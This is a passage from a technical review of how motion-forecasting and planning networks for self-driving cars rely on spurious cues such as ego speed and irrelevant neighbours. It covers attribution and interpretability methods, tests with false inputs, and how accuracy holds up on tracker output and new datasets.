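The paper's general conclusion that helpful and harmful contributions nearly cancel fits QEANet but not MTR and EDA. For those two models, removing the harmful neighbours reduces the error by 5 or 6 mm, while removing all neighbours raises it by at least a quarter.

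Dataset size may be part of the reason. nuScenes has about 1,000 scenes, so a network can more easily learn coincidences from it. QEANet's harmful neighbours also did much more damage on validation scenes than on training scenes, which is typical of overfitting. But BeTop was trained on the complete Waymo data and still lost a quarter of the improvement, whereas MTR and EDA used only a fifth of that data. BeTop predicts the paths of two interacting agents together, and this harder task may make errors more likely.

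These gains are unavailable in a moving car, because picking out the helpful neighbours requires knowing the true future path. Selecting neighbours this way also exaggerates the forecaster's faults. Suppose a forecast ends 1 m too far left, and ten neighbours each shift it by 0.1 m at random, five to the left and five to the right. With all ten, the error is still 1 m. Keeping only the five that happen to shift it to the right cuts the error to 0.5 m, although none of the ten carries any information.

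A neighbour can also be harmful in one scene without being a spurious cue, because the forecaster may have used it sensibly. If the target agent brakes nine times out of ten when the car ahead brakes, a good forecaster will predict braking, and using the car ahead will make the forecast worse in the tenth case.

### Disagreement between training runs

Comparing several training runs helps separate these possibilities. The researchers trained QEANet five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and counted how many of the five models each neighbour helped. If each result were a coin toss, all five would match for about 6 per cent of neighbours. The counts were close to the paper's random baseline. When the researchers ran one trained model five times with different random draws, the results were consistent for most neighbours, so the disagreement between the five models comes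 from training.

The low agreement among the five models suggests that each run acquires its own accidental sensitivities, as can happen when many different rules fit the training data about equally well. A shared cause, such as the car ahead in the tenth case or a coincidence in the training data that every run had learned, would mislead all five models.

However, the count does not account for the size of the effect. Most neighbours in a street scene are irrelevant, and if their values are close to zero, small differences between models can flip the sign. The five models might still agree well on the few neighbours that matter. Repeating the count with only the large values would show whether they do.

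The same problem affects the comparison with human labels, which used five MTR models. Neighbours that people had labelled as causal were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast, and many made it worse. Non-causal neighbours matched the random baseline, but this is not evidence of a fault, because an ideal forecaster would give them values of almost zero, with random signs.

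The sizes of the effects are more worrying. Non-causal neighbours that harmed all five models raised the negative log-likelihood by more than 4 on average, while causal neighbours that helped all five lowered it by only about 0.5. The harmful group contains the best candidates for a spurious cue shared by all five models. But a single confident wrong forecast can raise this score a lot, so a few scenes may account for much of the average.

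MTR can agree only weakly with human labels and still respond much more strongly to the deletion of causal agents, because the deletion test measures how much the forecast changes when a group is removed, while the label comparison counts how often each member of the group improves the forecast. MTR responds strongly to the road users people consider relevant, but often forecasts worse as a result.

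### Unfamiliar scenes and cheaper measures

Shapley values have the same weakness as group deletion, since most of the forecasts behind them come from scenes with missing road users. The formula gives every set size the same total weight, so with 24 neighbours, half the weight in each neighbour's value falls on versions of the scene with eleven or fewer of the others. If the forecaster does badly on such scenes, a neighbour may seem helpful only because it makes the scene look more normal.

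Makansi and colleagues checked for this by replacing neighbours with random players from other games, which keeps the number of neighbours constant. Their conclusions stayed the same. They ran the check on basketball, where the number of players hardly varies, so it provides little evidence about streets.

Many forecasters contain attention layers, which compute how much information to pass from each road user to another. *Importance is in your attention* (2022) proposes measuring a neighbour's importance by the size of what passes from it to the ego vehicle. This requires only one forecast and does not require the true future. However, it does not show whether the neighbour's information improves or worsens the forecast, and later layers may discard or cancel what an attention layer passes on. *Super Agents and Confounders* rejects attention weights as explanations, citing earlier research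 in which they often did not match other measures of importance.

Another option is to measure only how far the predicted path moves, as with the group deletions. *What Do They See?* (2026) does this for single objects in camera images, comparing the averages of several sampled paths so that a chance match does not hide a change. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) looks for image regions that reproduce the planned path when kept and change it when removed. Both measures can show that a path depends on a parked car, but deciding whether it should depend on the car requires a human label or a simulator.

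*CogSig-Mamba* (2026) measures how much each part of the motion history contributes by deleting it. Its forecaster divides five seconds of history into one-second windows and selects three of them. Removing a selected window moves the predicted endpoint by 4.6 m on average, compared with 0.46 m for an unselected one. This difference is largely a result of the design, because the network gives unselected windows zero weight. The forecaster almost never selects the older windows, so it depends mainly on the last three seconds.

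### Looking inside the model

Some researchers study a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as speed, from these numbers without changing the network. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) used probes for speed, acceleration, direction and type of road user on three forecasters: Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. The probes were generally accurate. For RedMotion on Waymo data, the speed probe chose the correct class 94.5 per cent of the time.

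A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the forecast may not depend on it. To test whether it does, Taş and Wagner computed the typical difference between the activations for fast and slow road users. Adding this difference to the activations sped up the predicted motion, and subtracting it slowed the motion down, almost in proportion to the amount added or subtracted.

They then simulated a place with slower drivers by halving the future speeds in Waymo's validation data. RedMotion's minADE on these data was 3.27 m, and subtracting a suitable amount of the speed difference lowered it to 1.17 m. The correction worked because the researchers knew the size of the shift. *Interpretable Representation Learning for Motion Forecasting* (Wagner, 2026) likewise presents the method as a way to adapt forecasts to slower driving styles.

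Moving the activations in one direction shortens the predicted path while the observed track stays the same, so this could be the internal mechanism behind path shrinkage. None of these studies tested whether a spurious cue shifts the activations in that direction. A direct test would be to raise the planted noise reading and measure how far the activations move along the speed direction.

The network may also confuse speed with agent type, because the direction from slow to fast is only 11 degrees from the direction from pedestrian to vehicle. Taş and Wagner expected the two directions to be close, since vehicles usually move faster than pedestrians. The confusion might still lead the network to predict too short a path for a fast pedestrian. Tests on runners and slow vans could show whether it does.

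Probes can find only the properties that researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*, trained one with 49,152 features on a small Wayformer, and about 27,000 of those features were active at least once.

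One feature was most active in left turns, and strengthening it bent the predicted paths to the left in randomly chosen scenes. Another seemed to respond to a single recorded scenario, a possible sign of memorisation. The researchers had to name the features by looking at examples, with no correct answers to check the names against. They warn that an irrelevant input could trigger a feature such as the one for left turns, but they do not show an example.

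Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, come closer to identifying a specific spurious cue. They studied GTRS, which plans the ego vehicle's path by scoring candidate paths on safety, progress and traffic rules. A feature for a car close ahead influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. They interpret this as a learned correlation, because cars often queue at lights. Part of the link may be legitimate, since a car stuck behind another cannot run a red light. Testing GTRS with a stopped car on a road without traffic lights would help separate the legitimate part from the spurious part.

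Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three features that seemed to harm several scores. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original planner without the autoencoder. The planner left the drivable area less often, but its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The traffic-light score barely changed, from 0.9987 to 0.9989. The gain therefore came at least partly from more cautious driving, and it is not evidence that the researchers removed the traffic-light correlation.

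Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, tested features by editing camera images while keeping the car's past motion and intended route the same. In one edit, changing a green light to red changed the planned path from driving straight ahead to stopping. They then strengthened individual features that had responded to such edits and measured the effect on braking. The direction of a feature's response matched that of its effect in 61 per cent of cases, but the correlation between the two was only 0.17, so a feature's reaction to a red light is a poor guide to whether it makes this planner brake.

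They also combined 9,000 images with three intended routes and two versions of the car's past motion. The image alone accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in the planner's internal features, the route for 26 per cent, the past motion for 24 per cent, and combinations of the three for the rest. These shares depend on how much the two past motions differed. They show that the car's past motion strongly affects these features, but they don't measure its effect on the planned path or how well the planner would drive without it.

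## Removing the vehicle's own speed and history from the input

Many driving models forecast the ego vehicle's path, which the car then follows. Researchers measure how much this forecast depends on ego status by removing or falsifying the reported speed and leaving the other inputs unchanged. In several models, the planned speed depends far more on the car's recent motion than on the camera images. It is hard to tell how much of this dependence is a fault, because a moving car does tend to keep moving. A comparison from October 2026 suggests that the training method matters as much as the input, since ego status made some planners drive worse and another drive better.

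### Why the last second predicts the next

Most of these models learn by imitation, meaning they are trained to reproduce what a human driver did in a recording. Human drivers usually change speed and direction slowly. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that 73.9 per cent of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough.

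Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the recording has ten frames per second. The speed is zero in about 300 frames, and the driver pulls away only in the last one. A model that never accelerates from zero speed is right in all but one of these frames without using the traffic light, but a car driven by this model would never pull away from the light.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) named this the inertia problem. In its simulator tests, cars trained by imitation stopped too often and had difficulty restarting. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) counts a failed drive as an inertia failure if the car stands still for the last eight seconds before time runs out. A vehicle pulling away in front can free a stuck car by giving the model another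 cue to move, but on an empty road the model has no such cue and the car stays stopped.

A model that relies on the car's own speed can also fail to brake for an obstacle. Human drivers slow down early for obstacles, so in recordings a fast car usually has a clear road ahead, and a model can learn to infer a clear road from high speed. If it then fails to slow down for a stopped car, the speed stays high, which the model treats as further evidence that the road is clear.

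A method that makes a car restart more readily may also make it hit other cars, so *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) studies both failures together.

Forecasts of other vehicles can contain the same error, but new observations correct it. The forecast doesn't affect whether a van pulls away, and if it does, the next observation shows it moving. When the ego vehicle follows a wrong forecast of its own path, its next speed reading matches that forecast and so doesn't correct the error.

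### In what sense past speed is spurious

A vehicle's past speed is a physical cause of its next position, but it determines later positions less closely. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s. Half a second later, it will have moved 5 m if the driver holds that speed and about 4.6 m if the driver brakes at 3 m/s², so the speed almost determines the car's position. After three seconds, the distances are 30 m and 16.5 m. The speed still limits where the car can be, but the driver's decision makes a difference of 13.5 m.

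A driver brakes for a reason, such as a red light or a pedestrian. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats such a hazard as a hidden common cause of both the driver's braking and the signs of braking in the recorded input.

Speed can also be a good reason for a decision. A faster car has to start braking earlier for the same obstacle, and a driver already at the speed limit has no reason to accelerate. As in the earlier example of the light that turns green, past motion is a spurious cue only when the model uses it as evidence that there is a reason to slow down or keep going.

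Based on this definition, researchers can test a model by changing only whether the car had been slowing down or speeding up, while keeping the scene and current speed the same. A driver who can see the road would usually make the same decision in both cases, so a model whose plan changes a lot is probably relying on the cue.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. A network learns to drive from images that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It can fit the recordings well by braking whenever the light is on. But when it drives, it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. If the dashboard is hidden in the training images, the network has to use the road instead.

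*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) points out that P(brake | light on) is very high in the recordings, but P(brake | do(light on)) is much lower. The latter equals P(brake), because switching on the light does not make anyone brake.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the input. All the networks predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. When they had to act, the networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or failed completely. In Pong, the extra input lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but lowered the game score too.

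Wang and colleagues compared driving networks with and without the car's past positions as input in the video game GTA V. The network that received past positions predicted human driving better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better), but it needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30 and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts varied widely, with spreads of 5.72 and 2.55, so they are weak evidence on their own.

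A planner may still need some information about the vehicle's own motion. Codevilla and colleagues kept the current speed as an input because a model without it cannot learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed.

### Blank cameras and false speeds

A test by Li and colleagues made ego status a central issue in research on self-driving models. They used VAD, a network that plans three seconds ahead from camera images and ego status, and compared its plans with the paths human drivers took in nuScenes. They replaced all the images with blank ones in some runs, and kept the images but changed the reported speed in others. They also trained Ego-MLP, a small network that receives only the vehicle's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and a driving command such as "turn left".

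| Model and input | Average distance error | Collision rate | Rate of crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, normal input | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |
| VAD, speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| VAD, speed raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |
| VAD, retrained without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
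| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

With blank images, VAD could no longer detect any objects, but its distance error rose by only 9 cm. Ego-MLP, which uses no images, had a slightly lower distance error than VAD. A low distance error on nuScenes is therefore no evidence that a planner uses its cameras.

Blank images did worsen the other two scores, raising the collision rate by almost two thirds and the rate of crossing the road edge by half. The images therefore affected some plans, mostly in ways that an average distance does not show. Li and colleagues separately found that map information reduced collisions in turns, which make up only about 13 per cent of the test scenes.

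VAD's errors when given false speeds are consistent with a planned path whose length is proportional to the reported speed. Halving the reported speed and raising it by half produced the same error, about half the error at zero speed. A driver who found the car at half its usual speed on a clear road would accelerate, but VAD apparently plans to continue at the lower speed. When the reported speed is zero, VAD plans almost no movement, as in the inertia problem.

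Some of this response is correct, because a slower car cannot cover the same distance in the next second. The false speed also conflicts with the images, and a planner cannot determine which is wrong. The errors therefore reflect both a physical dependence on speed and a spurious one.

Li and colleagues also trained a simple planner with and without ego status. With ego status, the planner learned much faster, and its internal map of the surroundings was most active close to the car, often behind it, instead of on the road ahead. This fits the earlier model of two matching cues, in which training stops improving the use of the weaker cue once the stronger one has removed the error.

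### Blanking one input at a time

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Alpamayo-1.5, a newer kind of model. Alpamayo-1.5 receives four camera views and the car's recent motion, writes a short chain of reasoning, and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

They took 120 clips of driving in the United States at moderate speeds on roads with curves. For each clip, they ran the model on its full input, then reran it with the cameras blanked, the motion history removed, only the turning part of that history removed, or the written reasoning swapped. They averaged six generated paths and measured how far this average moved along and across the direction of travel.

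Removing the history moved the plan along the road about ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. Swapping the reasoning had the smallest effect. The gap between history and cameras was much smaller for sideways movement, so the cameras matter much more for steering than for speed. When the researchers repeated the test on 120 clips of rare events, including work zones and dense pedestrian traffic, removing the history moved the plan along the road about twelve times as far as blanking the cameras.

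These ratios alone do not show that the dependence is spurious. Even a good planner's path could shift a lot when the car's history is removed, because the planner then has to estimate the car's speed in some other way. An estimate that is off by 2 m/s moves the end of a 6.4-second path by about 13 m.

The group also examined 273 recorded moments with a stationary object ahead. The planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.645) but not with the distance to the object (0.009). This is weak evidence too, because most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb and none required braking.

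### Adding an obstacle that requires braking

Cercola and colleagues ran a more informative test with pairs of simulated scenes that had the same site and motion history, but only one scene in each pair had a stationary obstacle in the lane. When the obstacle was present, 58.1 per cent of the planned paths ran into it. Yet a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal visual features whether an obstacle was there, so the information was in the network but had too little effect on the plan.

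Some of these collisions were unavoidable. When the researchers used the obstacle's exact position to steer path generation, 14.5 per cent of paths still hit it, all in scenes where it was only 8 m away. In the other scenes, the steering prevented contact without any change to the network's weights, so the model can generate a braking path but often does not.

In another test, the model drove through 38 reconstructed scenes in which the car ahead either continued or stopped. In 24 of them, the ego vehicle had to brake to avoid hitting the stopped car. It drove about 2 m/s slower than when the other car continued, but still hit it in 13 of the 24 scenes. With the same steering of the path, it had no collisions in these scenes. All the hazards in these tests are simulated, so the results do not give a collision rate for real roads.

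The paired scenes show that the model responds too weakly to the obstacle, but they do not prove that the speed history is the cause. To test this directly, one could run the same scenes with two histories that end at the same speed, one steady and one already slowing.

Removing the ego-status input may not help much, because video also shows how fast the car is moving. Cercola and colleagues tested VaVAM, a driving model that receives video but no explicit ego status. It collided as often as Alpamayo-1.5 when each drove the car, and it left the road in most drives. When they repeated a single frame instead of playing the video, so that nothing appeared to move, VaVAM's planned paths became too short to reach the obstacle.

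### Weaker dependence after retraining

*CausalVAD*, from March 2026, tests whether different training reduces the planner's dependence on the vehicle's own speed and history. It groups the training scenes into typical contexts, then takes the planner's information about objects and lanes and subtracts the part predictable from context alone. The table gives the average distance error on nuScenes for a small version of VAD and for the retrained network.

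| Reported speed | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| Halved | 3.80 m | 2.84 m |
| Raised by half | 4.08 m | 3.26 m |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 6.01 m |

Setting the speed to zero adds 6.20 m to the error of VAD-tiny and 4.26 m to that of CausalVAD, which is about 31 per cent less. Relative to its normal error, though, each network gets about nine times worse. The retraining made the planner more accurate but did not remove most of its sensitivity to speed. This is to be expected, because the described corrections apply to objects, other road users and the map, not to the speed input.

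A smaller error when the model is given a false speed is also not always an improvement. If the car really has slowed to half its previous speed, the plan has to start from the lower speed. The 100 m/s row mainly shows that CausalVAD responds less to an impossible reading, which is useful if a sensor fails but is little evidence of how it handles ordinary braking.

### Auditing the influence of other road users

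In *CADET* (June 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues instead measured how much the plan depends on things outside the car. They left ego status unchanged and removed other road users one at a time from the input to the planning stage of SparseDrive, another camera-based network. They also estimated whether each road user could physically affect the car, based on its position, speed, type and detection confidence.

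Over 81 nuScenes frames, removing a relevant road user changed SparseDrive's plan by 4.6 per cent on average, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5 per cent, so the model distinguishes fairly well between the two groups. But removing the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the plan by 4.8 per cent, about as much as removing an average relevant one. This exaggerates the problem, because it compares the largest of roughly 40 values per frame with an average.

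When Guo and colleagues removed the road users that their audit flagged as spurious, the distance error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 m. They attribute the small change to ego status dominating nuScenes scores, citing Li and colleagues. The change may also be small because the flagged road users had little effect on most plans. The audit cannot separate these explanations because it never varied the ego status.

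### The same input under two training methods

If ego status misleads a planner, the simplest remedy is to remove it. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that a planner drove better in simulation when given only the car's current position and heading than when also given its past motion. But the planner that performed best overall did receive speed and related measurements. Some of these were hidden at random during training so that it could not rely on them completely.

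A planner's own earlier plans can also mislead it. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All History Helps* that an earlier plan becomes outdated when the car brakes, stops or restarts. On nuScenes scenes with such changes, a network that learned when to disregard its previous plan had a 23.8 per cent lower collision rate at six seconds.

In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that training changes the effect of ego status. They trained planners with and without the car's speed, acceleration, steering angle and turning rate as inputs. Each planner then drove a simulated car through recorded scenes from nuPlan, a driving benchmark, while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The score, out of 100, combines safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules.

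| Network | Training | Without ego status | With ego status | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Imitation | 61.25 | 54.76 | −6.49 |
| Small network (MLP) | Imitation | 54.90 | 53.64 | −1.26 |
| Same small network | Trial in simulation | 78.79 | 90.38 | +11.59 |

In the third row, the planner learned by driving in a simulator. At each step it received a reward for being close to the recorded human driver's position and speed, so both methods used human driving as the target. Under imitation, however, the past motion in the input came from a human who had already responded to the traffic light, whereas in the simulator it came from the planner's own earlier actions.

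This difference can break the link between standing still and having a reason to wait. If the planner stays stopped at a green light while the recorded human drives away, it loses reward at every step until it follows. Zero speed is then no longer a reliable sign that waiting is right, but the planner can still use its speed to determine how hard it must accelerate to catch up. The planner's own actions now set its speed, so the hidden reason behind the human's behaviour no longer determines it.

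Canevaro and colleagues hypothesize a similar explanation. The same inputs helped under one training method and hurt under the other, which supports it, but the drop for the small imitation-trained network is only 1.26 points, and the table gives no spread between training runs. The table also doesn't compare transformers trained by trial and error with and without ego status. Training by trial and error took about 4.7 times as much computation and used a different selection of scenes. Those differences could explain much of the overall gap between the methods, but they do not obviously explain why the effect of the inputs reversed.

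Removing ego status can still be a good choice for an imitation-trained planner. Diffusion Planner, a larger imitation-trained network, scores 89.87 without extra ego status and about 10 points lower with it. The 89.87 is close to DriveMLP's 90.38, but DriveMLP leads more clearly, 86.51 to 82.80, when the simulated traffic reacts to the car.

Despite its higher score, DriveMLP may still use the vehicle's own speed as a sign that the road is clear. It sometimes brakes too late for obstacles in the lane. The cause is unknown because Canevaro and colleagues did not give it a false speed or compare matched scenes with and without a stopped car.

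## Tests with real sensor errors, new places and closed-loop driving

The tests described so far change an input deliberately, by adding a noise reading, deleting road users or falsifying a speed. In real use, inputs change because a tracker loses a car behind a lorry, a company starts driving in a new city, or the autonomous vehicle's own braking alters the traffic around it. Tests that reproduce these conditions give a better idea of how much accuracy a forecaster loses in practice, but the cause of the loss is harder to identify because many inputs change at once.

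In some of these tests, training the model on the same kind of input restores most of the lost accuracy. A smaller error on recorded data often does not lead to better driving in closed-loop tests.

### Detected positions instead of corrected ones

Most forecasting datasets contain tracks that people or offline software have corrected. A moving car has only the output of its own detector, which finds road users in each frame, and its tracker, which links the detections into tracks.

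Tracker output contains errors that corrected data lack. Measured positions jitter. If two measurements 0.4 seconds apart are each off by 0.2 m in opposite directions, the apparent speed is off by 1 m/s. The tracker may also break a car's history by treating it as a new car when it reappears from behind a lorry. It can also swap the labels of two cars in neighbouring lanes, so that each history contains a sideways jump of about 3.5 m that neither car made.

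In *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023) measured the resulting loss on nuScenes. They fed the output of seven trackers to AgentFormer and LaPred, two forecasters trained on corrected tracks. Their main score, forecasting precision, penalises missed vehicles and false detections as well as bad paths. A forecast counts as correct only if the detection is within 2 m of a real vehicle and the best path ends within 4 m of the vehicle's true final position. The table shows some of the LaPred results.

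| Input to LaPred | Forecasting precision | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected positions and identities | 0.757 | 1.21 m |
| Corrected positions, identities from a tracker | 0.730 | 1.35 m |
| VoxelNext (laser scanner) | 0.317 | 1.67 m |
| CenterPoint (laser scanner) | 0.285 | 1.60 m |
| MUTR3D, larger version (cameras) | 0.198 | 1.89 m |
| UniAD's tracker (cameras) | 0.180 | 2.14 m |

Much of the drop in precision comes from vehicles that the tracker missed, because a forecaster cannot predict the path of a vehicle that is not in its input. The tracking figures imply that VoxelNext missed about half of the vehicles and UniAD's tracker about two thirds. minADE covers only the vehicles the tracker found, and it still rises by 38 per cent with VoxelNext. Vehicles that are easy to detect may also be easier to forecast, so the true loss of accuracy could be larger.

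Identity switches did comparatively little damage to the forecasts. In the second row, the tracker switched identities 165 times and minADE rose by 12 per cent. Xu and colleagues also added each type of error to the corrected tracks separately, and found that position errors hurt the forecasts most.

Training the tracker and forecaster together, as UniAD does, did not solve the problem. On its own tracks, UniAD had lower forecasting precision than LaPred (0.117 against 0.143, with six paths each). Its minADE was better (1.84 m against 2.50 m), so the ranking depends on the metric.

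### Missing information or unfamiliar input

A forecast can get worse because the new input contains less information or because the model was not trained on input like it. Retraining the model on the new input helps separate these causes. Any error that disappears came from the mismatch between training and use. The remaining error may come from missing information, although imperfect retraining can leave some of the mismatch in place.

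Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LaPred on each tracker's output. Measured by minADE, this recovered about a third of the lost accuracy with VoxelNext and about 59 per cent with UniAD's tracker. They describe the gains as slight, which is true of forecasting precision. It rose by at most 0.022, because fine-tuning cannot restore vehicles the tracker missed. The comparison probably understates what retraining can do, because the fine-tuning data were cleaner than the test data. Perception models make fewer errors on the recordings used to train them.

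When the researchers replaced AgentFormer's hand-made map with one inferred from camera images by a network called SimpleBEV, minADE rose from 1.85 to 3.13 m. A blank map gave 2.75 m, so the inferred map was worse than no map. Fine-tuning on inferred maps brought minADE back down to 1.86 m, which shows that nearly all of the increase had come from the model's unfamiliarity with such maps. LaPred, which uses maps in another format, recovered only to 1.67 m after fine-tuning on inferred maps, no better than the 1.65 m it reached after fine-tuning without a map.

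The same pattern appears with short histories. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van has almost no recorded history, but benchmarks usually supply a complete one. *TaPD* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shortened the histories in two driving datasets and tested a forecaster called DeMo on them. The table gives DeMo's minADE with six predicted paths.

| Dataset | Full history | Short history, trained on full | Short history, trained on short |
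|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 (5 s cut to 1 s) | 0.658 m | 0.861 m | 0.675 m |
| Argoverse 1 (2 s cut to 0.5 s) | 0.606 m | 0.781 m | 0.669 m |

On Argoverse 2, the error of a DeMo model trained on five seconds of movement rises by 0.203 m when it receives only the last second. Training the model on one second instead avoids 0.186 m of that increase, or 92 per cent. On Argoverse 1, it avoids 64 per cent. The last second therefore contains nearly all the information that DeMo can use on Argoverse 2, but the model trained on five seconds cannot use that second well on its own.

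This failure has no obvious spurious cue. Every training example had the same history length, so the length could not have been correlated with anything. The result fits Kang and colleagues' finding that networks behave poorly on unfamiliar inputs. The model may also have learned to rely on older positions it did not need.

Fan and colleagues shortened recorded histories instead of using real occlusions. They shortened every road user's history together, whereas a parked van hides only the people behind it. The first real observations of a road user are also likely to be noisier than the end of a clean recorded track. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* identifies a clear need for a benchmark that reproduces such conditions.

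### New kinds of scene within one dataset

The ControlledShifts benchmark by Navarro and colleagues keeps the sensors and data format the same and varies the kind of scene. It has two splits besides the one based on irrelevant road users. For the first, the researchers score each scene by how much the movements of nearby road users threaten the ego vehicle, and hold out the riskiest 15 per cent. For the second, they convert each road map into a graph, group similar graphs and hold out the most distinctive groups. The held-out roads are mostly long, straight corridors.

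They summarise each forecaster with two scores, both based on the ratio

ρ = error of a reference ÷ error of the forecaster.

They compute ρ once on familiar scenes and once on held-out ones, take the square root of the product of the two values, and average the results over five error measures. For *quality*, the reference is a small network that receives no map and no information about other road users. For *stability*, the reference is the same type of forecaster trained and tested on a random split.

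A forecaster can be less stable than a context-free model but far more accurate on both familiar and held-out scenes. Suppose the context-free model has an error of 5 m everywhere, so its stability is exactly 1. Another forecaster has an error of 1 m on familiar scenes and on a random split, and 1.3 m on held-out scenes. Its stability is √(1 × 1/1.3), or 0.88, but its quality is √(5 × 5/1.3), or 4.4.

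The actual results look much like this. The middle columns show how much minADE rises from familiar to held-out scenes, and the last two give the published scores averaged over the three splits.

| Forecaster | Many irrelevant road users | Risky scenes | New road layouts | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free network | +6% | +8% | +0.4% | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| AutoBot | +30% | +23% | +18% | 2.28 | 0.84 |
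| SceneTransformer | +35% | +14% | +26% | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Wayformer | +23% | +9% | +10% | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| MTR | +24% | +13% | +10% | 2.24 | 0.99 |

The context-free network is the most stable but the least accurate, with a minADE of 2.71 m on the new road layouts, compared with 1.15 m for Wayformer. It looks robust because it does not use the inputs that change, as with a constant-velocity forecast in the deletion tests.

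ViP3D, one of the jointly trained models that Xu and colleagues tested, is an extreme example. Its minADE was 3.54 m with both an accurate map and a blank one. On the same tracks, LaPred had an error of 2.37 m.

Small differences in stability mean little, because Navarro and colleagues trained each forecaster only once per split. Even on familiar scenes, the context-free network's minADE ranges from 2.70 to 4.82 m between splits. Differences in scene difficulty and chance variation in training could both contribute. Traffic is also faster in the held-out corridors, so the same percentage error in speed produces a larger error in metres there.

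Average distance error also understates the danger. In the risky scenes, the mean minADE over the five models rises by 14 per cent, while the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 m of another road user rises by 26 per cent.

### New datasets and new cities

In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained forecasters on Waymo data and tested them on Argoverse 2, then compared the results with their earlier tests of forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo. To make the datasets comparable, they gave the models five seconds of history, had them predict the next 4.1 seconds, and removed map details that only one dataset had.

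Models trained on Waymo transferred worse than those trained on Argoverse 2. The researchers had expected the opposite, because Waymo provided more than twice as many training examples. For their own model, EP-Q, the error of the most likely path fell by 2 per cent when the model was transferred from Argoverse 2 to Waymo, but rose by 78 per cent when it was transferred from Waymo to Argoverse 2.

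These percentages compare a model's error on the new dataset with its error on the old one, so they also depend on which dataset is harder. Comparing the model with the same network trained on the new dataset removes most of the effect of that difference in difficulty.

| Training data | Test data | Error after transfer | Error when trained on the test dataset | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
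| Waymo | Argoverse 2 | 1.46 m | 1.16 m | +26% |
| Argoverse 2 | Waymo | 1.14 m | 0.82 m | +39% |

By this comparison, EP-Q loses accuracy in both directions, slightly more when moving to Waymo. Much of the surprising asymmetry comes from Argoverse 2 being harder to predict. The Waymo-trained reference in the second row benefits from a larger training set, so the remaining difference is weak evidence that either direction is worse.

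Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the asymmetry. The first is that Waymo's makers chose scenes for the manoeuvres that follow the first 1.1 seconds. With five seconds of history, many of those manoeuvres are over before the forecast begins, which makes the training task easier. The second is that positions in Argoverse 2 are noisier, so for models trained on Waymo, the test data are noisier than the training data. This explanation resembles the artificial noise cue, but they did not vary the noise separately and leave the question open.

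Model design also matters. EP-Q represents paths as polynomials, smooth curves that cannot follow every jitter in the data. When trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, it had a minADE of 0.61 m with six paths, compared with 0.70 m for QCNet, a network about 22 times as large. QCNet was more accurate on Waymo itself. It ran out of memory during training on Waymo, so the researchers had to limit the number of road users and map elements it received.

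Different driving datasets can cover the same places. nuScenes and nuPlan, for example, both contain recordings from Boston and Singapore, so a model trained on all of nuPlan could score well on nuScenes by memorizing streets. To prevent this, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained only on nuPlan's Pittsburgh scenes before testing on nuScenes in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*.

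Training on several datasets may reduce the loss of accuracy on a new one. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, trained forecasters on four datasets and tested them on nuPlan. Wayformer's minADE rose only from 0.50 to 0.57 m, though one of the four datasets was nuScenes, so some of nuPlan's cities were also in the training data. In 50 nuPlan scenes selected for close interactions, the error was 0.87 m, so difficult traffic affected this model more than the change of dataset did.

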